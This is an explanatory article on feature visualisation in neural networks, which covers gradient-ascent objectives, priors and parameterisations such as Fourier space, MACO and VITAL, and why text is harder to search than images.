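# Feature visualisation beyond images: why the method needs an input space it can search

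## What feature visualisation is and the ideas it rests on

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what a part of a trained neural network detects. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label, and along the way it computes many intermediate numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. Feature visualisation picks one of these numbers and constructs an input that makes it as large as possible. If the resulting picture is full of dog fur, that is a reason to think the number tracks fur. The part of the network under study is called the unit, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Many researchers call the method activation maximisation, and some who work on language models call it dreaming.

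### The objective

Write f(x) for the activation of the unit when the network receives the input x. The method looks for

x* = argmax f(x),

that is, the x at which f is largest, while the weights keep the values that training gave them. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the problem in this form, with the added condition that x must have a fixed length. Sixteen years later Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, started from the same formula for two quite different kinds of image network.

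Feature visualisation changes a network's input while keeping its weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on given inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that both use backpropagation, which calculates how much a result would change if each number feeding into it changed slightly. Anyone who can train a network therefore has most of the code for visualising its units, provided they have access to the weights.

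### Gradient ascent on the input

The usual way to look for x* is gradient ascent. The gradient of f is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the input, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Start from some input, often random noise, compute the gradient, move the input a small step along it, and repeat:

x(new) = x(old) + step size × gradient of f at x(old).

Suppose a unit computes f(x) = 3a + 4b from an input of two numbers, a and b. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. If the search starts at (1, 0), where f = 3, and follows the gradient with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), where f = 5.5. Each further step adds another 2.5, so after a hundred steps the input is (31, 40) and f is 253. There is no best input, because moving further along the gradient always increases f, so the search continues until someone stops it.

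If we now require the input to have length 1, so that a² + b² = 1, we must shrink it back to that length after every step. The first step again leads to (1.3, 0.4), which shrinks to about (0.96, 0.29), where f is 4.04. The next two steps give 4.56 and 4.80. The search settles at (0.6, 0.8), where f = 5, the highest value for any input of length 1. This input is the unit's weights, (3, 4), divided by their length. The same holds for any unit that is a weighted sum of its inputs, and Erhan and colleagues used this fact to explain why the method returns a scaled copy of the weights for a unit in a network's first layer.

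A penalty on length can replace the fixed length. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a multiple λ of the squared length from the score. In the small example, that means maximising 3a + 4b − λ(a² + b²). With λ = 2.5, the answer is again (0.6, 0.8). A larger λ gives a shorter input pointing the same way.

Some constraint is always needed, and in practice a limit on size is seldom enough. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image that looks like coloured static but strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output. Researchers add further constraints to get pictures they can read. According to an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, they tend to keep the adjustments that make the pictures easier to understand. A readable picture is therefore weak evidence that the network's units are readable in general.

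In a real network, the gradient also changes from one input to another, so the search can end at a local maximum, an input that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running the search from nine random starting points per unit. On networks trained on handwritten digits or on natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the results no longer matched. They suspected that the method had worked so well on the smaller inputs because those inputs were simple.

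### What can serve as a unit

The optimisation target can be anything in the network that yields a single number for each input. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the common choices for image networks, most of which appear in the table below. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same small filter at every position in the image.

| Unit | Number to maximise |
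|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation, at one position in the image |
| Channel | The activations of one filter, combined over all positions |
| Whole layer | The sum of the squares of all activations in the layer |
| Class score | The network's evidence for one label, before conversion to a probability |
| Direction | The layer's activations, each multiplied by a chosen weight and added up |

The search produces different images depending on whether it maximises a class score or a class probability. Suppose a classifier has two labels that both score 2 on some image, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. If the search lowers the second score to −1 and leaves the first alone, the probability of the first label rises to about 95 per cent, although the image contains no more evidence for it. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and got clearer pictures from the score. The probability may be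 better at showing what distinguishes one class from similar ones, because an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala" as well, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Olah and colleagues also preferred the score, but thought the probability was a sound target when a strong model of natural images constrains the search.

Most of the recent work on language models uses directions. A layer's activations form a list of numbers that can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons, and a direction along one axis corresponds to a single neuron. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) name four sources of directions in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*: the latents of sparse autoencoders (explained below), the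 weights of simple classifiers trained on activations, vectors that people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and vectors derived from how further training changes a model.

### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often have no single meaning. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are awkward for feature visualisation because the input that activates one most strongly may show only one of the things it detects, or an odd blend of several.

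The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can record more properties of the data than it has neurons if each property has its own direction and the directions overlap. With two neurons, it could store three properties along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both the first and third properties, so it looks polysemantic. The overlap causes interference, since an input with only the first property also registers partly along the third direction. The network can tolerate this if each property is rare, because the properties then seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture determines the neuron axes, while training determines the meaningful directions, which need not align with those axes.

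Superposition cannot be the only reason a neuron has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Exactly one of four properties, A to D, is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a full-sized trained model.

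### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful directions are not the neurons, someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained for this purpose on the activations of the first. Let h be the list of activations at some layer. The SAE computes a longer list of numbers, z, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z_i = max(0, e_i · h + c_i)

h ≈ b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

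Each entry of z is an SAE latent. Its encoder direction e_i determines how strongly it responds to h, the constant c_i sets the threshold for responding, and its decoder direction d_i is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of z, so for any one input nearly all latents are zero and a few together account for h. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion lists of activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they examined one with 4,096 in detail.

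Many SAEs now add a threshold. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) explains that in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, a latent counts as active only above a level learned in training. Its activation is exactly zero below that level.

To visualise latent i, one maximises z_i over inputs to the original model. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses this objective. *ContextBench* (2025) explains that latents are preferable to neurons because each latent ideally stands for a single concept, which makes it a more precise target. The evidence is that latents tend to have fewer meanings than neurons, so some may still have several.

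### Tokens, embeddings and one-hot vectors

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then replaces each token with its position in that vocabulary. If the vocabulary were just "the", "cat", "sat" and "mat", in that order, the sentence "the cat sat" would become 1, 2, 3. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more.

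The model keeps a table with one row per token. Each row is that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. If "cat" has the second row, and that row is (0.9, 0.2), the model uses those two numbers for "cat" in its calculation. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The one-hot vector for "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and multiplying it by the table gives the second row, (0.9, 0.2). The whole sentence becomes a grid of three rows and four columns with a single 1 in each row.

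Looking up a row and multiplying give the same numbers, but only multiplication provides a gradient. As Cardoso and colleagues explain, it lets backpropagation assign a slope to every entry of the grid, including the zeros. Each slope estimates how the activation would change if a little more of that token were present at that position. It is only an estimate, because a real sentence can't contain a fraction of a token such as "mat".

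In a language model, a unit also has a separate activation for each token, so the researcher must decide which to count. Cardoso and colleagues use the value at the last token, while De Schamphelaere and colleagues use the highest value at any token. If a unit responds only at the word "cat", the sentence "the cat sat" would score zero under the first rule and high under the second. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a text activates a unit, even if they measure the same activations.

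### Real inputs that activate a unit

Another way to learn what a unit detects is to run the network over a large collection of real inputs and keep those that activate the unit most, called its dataset examples. For images, researchers commonly look at the top nine. For text, they keep short passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues, for example, ran their model over 10 million tokens in overlapping 64-token windows and picked the windows containing the strongest response. Cardoso and colleagues call this search the standard approach for language models.

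Searching a dataset for the inputs that produce the highest activations is as old as feature visualisation itself. Erhan and colleagues described this method first, then asked why the search should be limited to inputs in the dataset. They also noted its main difficulty, which is deciding how many examples to keep and what those examples have in common. Dataset examples remain useful even when one prefers to construct inputs, because activations have no natural scale. A value of 12 means little until one knows whether the best real input reaches 10 or 100.

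### Origins

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues searched for such preferred stimuli in artificial networks, using optimisation instead of a set of test images. They stated that the method assumes inputs that can be displayed and that mean something to people. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a classifier with 1,000 kinds of object. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post published that June, brought the method to a wide public with pictures generated from noise or ordinary photographs. One network's pictures of dumbbells included a muscular arm, perhaps because its training images never showed a dumbbell without one. The code was released two weeks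 later as *DeepDream* (2015). In 2017 Olah and colleagues brought the scattered techniques together in an article that is still the usual reference for images. The method has received much less attention in language models. In 2026 Cardoso and colleagues still described it as underexplored there, because text consists of separate tokens, which a gradient cannot adjust in small steps.

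## How to construct an image that activates a unit

Constructing an image for a unit takes seven steps:

1. Choose the unit and the number to maximise.
2. Choose a starting image, usually random noise.
3. Choose the parameterisation, the set of numbers that the search adjusts and then converts into an image. In the simplest case these are the pixels themselves.
4. Compute the gradient and take a small step, many times over.
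5. Apply a prior at each step, meaning any penalty, constraint or random change that keeps the image close to real ones.
6. Stop, usually after a fixed number of steps.
7. Repeat the search in a way that favours different results.

Most of the research concerns the parameterisation and the prior, because a plain search over pixels tends to produce images that nobody can read.

### Objective, starting image and stopping point

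For a classifier's output, maximising the class score usually gives clearer pictures than maximising the probability. Olah and colleagues considered whether this was because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, makes the search harder. They tried an equivalent objective that is easier to optimise, but it did not seem to do better than the raw probability.

For a direction v, the search can increase the dot product of v with the layer's activations by making all the activations larger, whether or not they point along v. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies directions that stand for concepts, therefore divides by the length of the activations:

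score = (activations · v) / length of the activations.

If v is (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both score 0.6, because only turning the activations towards v raises the score.

Neighbouring units can respond to much the same images, which requires a different correction. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a network that predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of a person's brain as they watch a video. They treated the average predicted activity in each of seven visual regions as a unit. Maximising one region's activity tended to activate many others, so they instead maximised the average in the target region minus the average over the rest of the cortex. This worked for five of the seven regions. The image for V2 still activated V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and the image for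 V3 activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179).

A search can end at a poor local maximum, so Bladon and Bent ran each one from five random starts and took the image with the highest final activation as the main result. All five images for the brain's face region contained facial features, in varying arrangements. The agreement between runs is a little weaker than their figure suggests, because they replaced one of the five images with the clearest face the procedure had ever produced.

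Few searches run until the image stops changing. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps and found that images kept improving, though more and more slowly, if the search continued. Zhu and Cangelosi took 1,000 steps, and Bladon and Bent took 3,000. The number of steps affects the image, so anyone who publishes an image should report how many steps were used.

### Why a search without a prior produces noise

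A search that maximises only the activation usually ends in fine speckle, like the coloured static that activated the "bell pepper" output. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit receives a row of four pixels, each measured as a difference from mid-grey, and computes

f = 3p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃ − p₄.

Suppose a unit computes f = 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ from a row of four pixels. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If all four equal p, then f is 4p, so on such inputs the unit behaves like a brightness detector. But the gradient of f is (3, −1, 3, −1), so a search that follows it brightens two pixels and darkens the other two. Among rows of length 1, a uniform row of four 0.5s gives f = 2, while the best row, about (0.67, −0.22, 0.67, −0.22), gives f = 4.47. The striped row more than doubles the activation but reveals little about how the unit behaves on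 photographs.

Fine patterns of this kind are called high-frequency, because brightness rises and falls many times across the image. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient of a real network often has large high-frequency components, whereas photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Olah and colleagues explain this only partly by the operations that shrink an image inside the network by skipping or merging positions. During backpropagation, these operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The speckle also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates the image.

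### Penalties and blurring

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ].

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the squared length of the image, which discourages extreme pixel values but does not penalise speckle in particular. Total variation does penalise speckle in particular, and one common version sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

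In the four-pixel example, the uniform row has no variation and keeps its score of 2. The three neighbouring pairs in the striped row each differ by about 0.89, which gives a total variation of 2.4. With λ = 2, the striped row's score drops from 4.47 to −0.33. But the penalty also applies to real edges, so the row (0, 0, 0.7, 0.7), which is dark on one side and light on the other, loses about 1 point.

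Another option is to blur the image slightly after each step. Olah and colleagues explain that this amounts to penalising each frequency, with a heavier penalty for higher ones, so blurring suppresses edges too. A bilateral filter reduces the damage by averaging only pixels of similar colour, which preserves sharp boundaries. One can also blur the gradient instead of the image. High frequencies then build up only if they persist in the gradient from step to step.

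Penalties are still used. *SALVE* (2025) constructs images for SAE latents by optimising with penalties on squared length and total variation, and randomly changes the image at each step.

Any penalty affects what the image shows. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this precise. The image that maximises f(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

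exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor acts as an assumption about which images are likely, regardless of the unit. Total variation makes flat images the most likely, so a picture may be smooth because of the penalty rather than the unit.

Zhou and colleagues add that the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but that sequence will practically never occur. Similarly, a search for the image that activates a unit most can return one that resembles nothing the network normally receives.

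### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Speckle usually works only if every pixel is in exactly the right place, whereas a dog's ear is still an ear after it moves by five pixels. The search can exploit this difference by changing the image at random before each step and maximising the average result:

x* = argmax of the average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ.

Shifting the striped row by one pixel, with the last pixel moved to the front, reduces its activation from 4.47 to −2.68. If both positions are equally likely, the average is 0.89, well below the uniform row's activation of 2, which shifting doesn't change. Random shifts therefore remove the advantage of the stripes, even without a penalty on edges.

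At each step, Olah and colleagues added a 16-pixel border to the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cut off the border.

These changes lower the activation that the search can reach, but a higher activation does not indicate a better image. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports both effects for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Images in the style of Olah and colleagues reached an average class score of 12.4 without random transformations and 3.22 with them. The transformations also brought the images closer to photographs, lowering their FID, a measure of the statistical distance between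 two collections of images, from 312.5 to 259.0.

### Searching in Fourier space

A change of parameterisation can also discourage speckle. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light and dark to the finest stripes. The Fourier transform, written F, converts an image into a list of complex numbers, z, with one for each wave. The magnitude of each number is the wave's strength, and its phase determines where the light and dark bands lie. The inverse transform, F⁻¹, turns the list back into an image. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts z:

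x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z), with z* = argmax f(F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of z by its own scale factor in w. These factors are large for low frequencies and small for high ones, as are the strengths of the waves in real photographs.

The four-pixel example needs only two waves, uniform brightness u and stripes s, so the row is (u + s, u − s, u + s, u − s). The activation becomes 4u + 8s. With a step size of 0.1, one step adds 0.4 to u and 0.8 to s, so the stripes grow twice as fast as the brightness. If the stripes have a scale factor of ¼, so that s = s′/4, the activation is 4u + 2s′. One step then adds 0.4 to u and 0.2 to s′, which raises s by only 0.05, so the brightness grows eight times as fast as the stripes.

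This changes only the route of the search, not the set of possible images or the activation each one produces. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to better local maxima, but they found that it seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other prior switched off.

Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and let the search adjust three uncorrelated numbers, c, for each pixel. A fixed matrix L converts them into colours:

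(red, green, blue) = L c, where L times its transpose equals the measured covariance.

A step in c then tends to produce colour combinations that occur in photographs. A final function, such as the sigmoid that Bladon and Bent used, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Another way to suppress speckle is to leave out the highest frequencies. Bladon and Bent built images of 256 by 256 pixels from a grid of only 64 by 64 Fourier coefficients and set the rest to zero. When they allowed colour, which triples the number of values to adjust, high-frequency texture reappeared as a pink and teal overlay on the face. Colour barely raised the activation, from 0.339 to 0.343, so they used grey images for their main results.

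Researchers still use the Fourier parameterisation. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to SAE latents in images of 128 by 128 pixels.

### Finding the other things a unit responds to

If a unit has several meanings, repeating the search from new noise does not always reveal them all, since different starts can lead to variations on the same picture. Olah and colleagues instead construct several images at once and reward differences between them.

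Their measure of difference comes from research on artistic style. For each image, they take the activations of one layer and compute a table G, called a Gram matrix, with an entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (activation of i × activation of j).

An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places. Since the sum runs over all positions, the table records which textures and shapes occur together but not where they are. The diversity term compares the tables of all pairs of images:

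D = − sum over all pairs a ≠ b of cos(G_a, G_b).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The search maximises the sum of the activations plus a multiple of D. Making two images alike lowers D, so the search favours images that activate the unit in different ways.

In *Feature Visualization*, the single image for one neuron contained eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mainly detects fur. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, supported this. The same procedure showed that another neuron responds to several kinds of ball, and revealed the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

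The diversity term can also mislead. In Olah and colleagues' experiments, pushing the images to differ introduced unrelated details, such as eyes, and did not separate the images as a person would, for example into footballs and tennis balls. Real images can provide more natural divisions. One can cluster the network's activations on a dataset and construct an image for each cluster, or start the search from different dataset examples. According to *Feature Visualization*, the second approach had only limited success.

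### Why deeper and newer networks were harder

Combining Fourier space, decorrelated colours and random transformations gave clear pictures on GoogLeNet and VGG, two networks from 2014. Both are convolutional, meaning they apply small filters at every position in an image. The noise returned on deeper convolutional networks and on vision transformers.

Fel and colleagues examined it by constructing ten images for each of 1,000 classes on a vision transformer and averaging their spectra. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this with VGG or the even older LeNet. They suggest that the scale factors, which only slow the growth of high frequencies, may no longer be enough in very deep networks. As networks got deeper, practitioners had added more and stronger random transformations, but these did not solve the problem.

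The failure is partial. Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier parameterisation on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and reported that the images for the "ladybug" class had red and black spots on all four. The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues responded by taking the strength of the waves away from the search. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), writes each entry of z as r e^(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. It sets r to the average magnitude of that wave in a large collection of photographs and adjusts only φ:

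φ* = argmax of the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))) over random transformations τ.

In the four-pixel example, the search could swap the light and dark stripes but could never strengthen them. Fixing r halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need to choose λ or the scale factors. Fel and colleagues chose to adjust the phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase, not by magnitude. They kept only two random transformations, adding a little noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image, and ran the search for 256 steps.

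To test the images, they made 500 on each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For images made on ResNet50V2, a deep convolutional network, the classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's images, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the older Fourier method. For images made on a vision transformer, the figures were 48 to 84 per cent for MACO and 25 to 62 per cent for the Fourier method.

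They also tested whether the images helped people predict a network's behaviour. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one that would activate the unit more. Some groups could consult constructed images of the unit, while a control group had none. Among 174 participants, the odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO's images as with none. Images from the older method did not significantly improve the odds. The transformer was the hardest network to predict.

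All the units in this test were class outputs, which have familiar names. The results for units inside a network are less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues constructed images for 100 latents from DINOv3, a recent image network, and asked four people to rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a common concept. MACO averaged 1.92, while a method that uses a diffusion model (a network trained to generate realistic images) averaged 2.92 at a similar level of activation. MACO is still used, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), where the objective is the sum of several neurons' activations.

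### VITAL: matching real images instead of maximising

Even with a natural spectrum, MACO's images often repeat one motif, because every copy adds to the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) therefore drops maximisation and searches for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real reference images. For a class output, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most.

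The comparison works channel by channel, in several layers. Suppose that a channel has the activations (5, 1, 4, 6) at four positions in the constructed image. In the reference images, the sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 7, which means one strong response and little else. VITAL pairs the values by rank: the lowest with the lowest, and so on up. The target for the constructed image is therefore (1, 0, 0, 7), and the loss is the average squared difference,

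(4² + 1² + 4² + 1²) / 4 = 8.5.

To reduce it, the search lowers three activations and raises the fourth, so three of the four copies of the motif fade. The targets depend only on rank, so the search can put the strong response at any position. Görgün and colleagues report the drawbacks of this freedom: local detail gets lost, and objects with a complicated layout, such as ambulances, come out badly.

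For units inside the network, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. Without this weighting, an image for a unit that detects animals' ears might include grass because the animals in the reference photographs often stand on it.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on five networks, constructing three images for each class. They then used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, to classify the images. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP assigned to the right class. They ran DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses the statistics of a network's activations, on only two of the networks.

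| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The gap is large, but the test favours VITAL, because a method that imitates photographs of a class should produce images recognisable as that class, even if the unit relies on only one detail of those photographs. MACO's results also depend heavily on the settings. ResNet50 itself recognised 29 per cent of MACO's images at 224 by 224 pixels, but only 2 per cent at 1,024 by 1,024.

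A test on 90 units inside ResNet50 does not use class names. It measured how often a constructed image activated a unit more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activated it most. VITAL's images did so 56 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the Fourier method and 26 per cent for MACO. Under these settings, VITAL, which copies real activations, was better at producing strong activation than the other two methods, which maximise it directly.

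The main user study had 58 participants and three parts. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a given class name, for ten classes, and then how well images for ten inner units matched the real image pieces that activate those units. VITAL received far more scores of 4 and 5 than its competitors in both parts, but the second gives it an advantage because its images are built to match such pieces. The third part gives the best evidence because participants didn't see the class name. They described nine images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the name, on a scale where 1 means identical. VITAL's median was more than 0.2 above its competitors'.

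A second study, with 42 participants, used the task with partly covered photographs. For class outputs, participants were right 100 per cent of the time with either VITAL or DeepInversion, 93 per cent with MACO and 90 per cent with the Fourier method. For inner units, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. The study covered only four class outputs and nine inner units, and Görgün and colleagues report no control group without images. Such a group may do well on an easy version of the task. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, people who saw no constructed images were right 83 per cent of the time.

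VITAL's images are clearer, but they depend on the reference data. When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, the share of generated images that CLIP recognised fell from 67 per cent to 61, 56 and 47 per cent. The unit was the same throughout, and ResNet50 still classified more than 99 per cent of the images correctly. With references chosen at random, regardless of class or activation, the images became incoherent.

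MACO also uses photographs, but only to compute one average spectrum, which it uses for every unit. VITAL needs a new set of reference photographs for each unit, and that set largely determines what can appear in the image. Görgün and colleagues made use of this by grouping the references first, which gave them separate images of a burrito and a dog's body for a channel that responds to both. But if a unit responds to something missing from the collection, VITAL has no reference image from which to show it.

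## What the search requires of an input space

Feature visualisation works on images partly because of what images are. A program can brighten one pixel by a tiny amount and still have an image. One gradient gives the slope for every pixel, and a short step along it raises the activation by about as much as the slopes predict. Photographs share known regularities, such as their spectrum, which help to keep the result close to real images. And people recognise fur or a face at a glance. These properties suggest five requirements for using the method on any kind of input:

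1. Validity: every point the search reaches is an input, or someone can convert it into one.
2. Guidance: something, usually a gradient, indicates which change will raise the activation.
3. Smoothness: small changes have small effects, so the guidance stays reliable over the length of a real step.
4. Plausibility: someone can write down a prior that keeps the results close to real inputs.
5. Readability: a person can tell what the result contains.

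A set of inputs with the first four properties is a searchable input space. This list comes from analysing cases in which the method worked or failed. No single author has proposed it, and someone else might divide the cases differently.

### Points that are not inputs

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler tried to construct text that strongly activates single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They point out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red". There are, however, points between the two words' embeddings. If "green" is (0.2, 0.8) and "red" is (0.8, 0.2), a search over embeddings can stop at (0.5, 0.5). The network processes this vector like any other, and it may strongly activate the neuron, but no token has that embedding.

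Embedding space meets every requirement except validity. The gradient with respect to an embedding is exact, and the steps can be as short as one likes. However, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that the search can end far from every token, and that rounding the result to the nearest token can produce a low activation.

Stored images are discrete too, but rounding does far less harm to them than to text, where neighbouring tokens are far apart. A pixel value usually has 256 levels, so a search that ends at 0.5013 on a scale from 0 to 1 must round to 128/255, or about 0.5020, which is too small a change to matter much.

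### No slope to follow

Guidance can fail even on images. An SAE latent computes max(0, e · h + c) from a layer's activations, h. Suppose c is −5 and the starting image gives e · h = 2. The sum is −3, so the latent's activation is 0. A small change to the image that raises e · h to 2.1 leaves the activation at 0. The gradient is zero, so the search never moves, even though every nearby image is valid. A simple fix here is to maximise e · h + c itself, which the same change raises from −3 to −2.9.

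The difficulty can be harder to avoid in text. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for some latents to looking for a needle in a haystack, because a latent may respond to only one token in the vocabulary. If all the other tokens produce about the same activation, comparing them doesn't help find the token that activates the latent.

A search can work without a gradient by trying changes and keeping those that help, but only if some of the changes make a noticeable difference.

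### Steps that are too long

A gradient predicts the effect of a change accurately only near the current input. Suppose a unit computes f(x) = x − x². At x = 0, its slope is 1. For a step of 0.01, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.01, and the true gain is 0.0099. For a step of 3, it predicts a gain of 3, but f falls by 6.

A search over pixels can take a short step and then compute a new gradient, but a search over tokens has to jump from one embedding to another, and even the nearest may be too far away for the gradient to be accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models handle badly, criticises earlier methods for overlooking this limit and restricts its own search to a small neighbourhood of tokens.

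Bäuerle and Wexler found a neuron in BERT that responded strongly to the word "for" at a certain place in a sentence. When they replaced "for" with the tokens whose embeddings were most similar, none of these was among the thirty that activated the neuron most. The neuron's response did not extend to the neighbours of "for", so a search can come very close to the right token without any sign that it has done so. Neither validity nor guidance was the problem, because every replacement was a real token and they could measure the neuron's response to it directly.

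When the activation changes this abruptly, the result depends heavily on chance. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, each time starting from a different random text. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. By contrast, Erhan and colleagues found that most of their searches on small images led to roughly the same pattern.

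### Why size is not the obstacle

The number of possible inputs does not explain why text is harder to search than images, because there are far more possible images than short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ texts of ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. No computer could try them all, and the same is true of images.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 adjustable numbers. If each has 256 levels, there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. The text and image spaces are more alike in how many neighbours an input has. There are 499,990 ways to change one token in the ten-token text, since each token can become any of 49,999 others, and about 301,000 ways to move one of the image's numbers up or down by one level.

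| | Image of 224 by 224 pixels | Text of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What the search can change | 150,528 numbers | 10 tokens |
| Possible inputs | about 10^362,500 | about 10^47 |
| Inputs one smallest change away | about 300,000 | about 500,000 |

A single gradient gives an image search the slopes for all 150,528 numbers, so the search doesn't need to try its 300,000 neighbours. It can change all the numbers at once, and as long as the changes are small, their effects roughly add up. Suppose every slope is 0.01 and the search increases each number by 0.001. Each change contributes 0.00001, and together they raise the activation by about 1.5.

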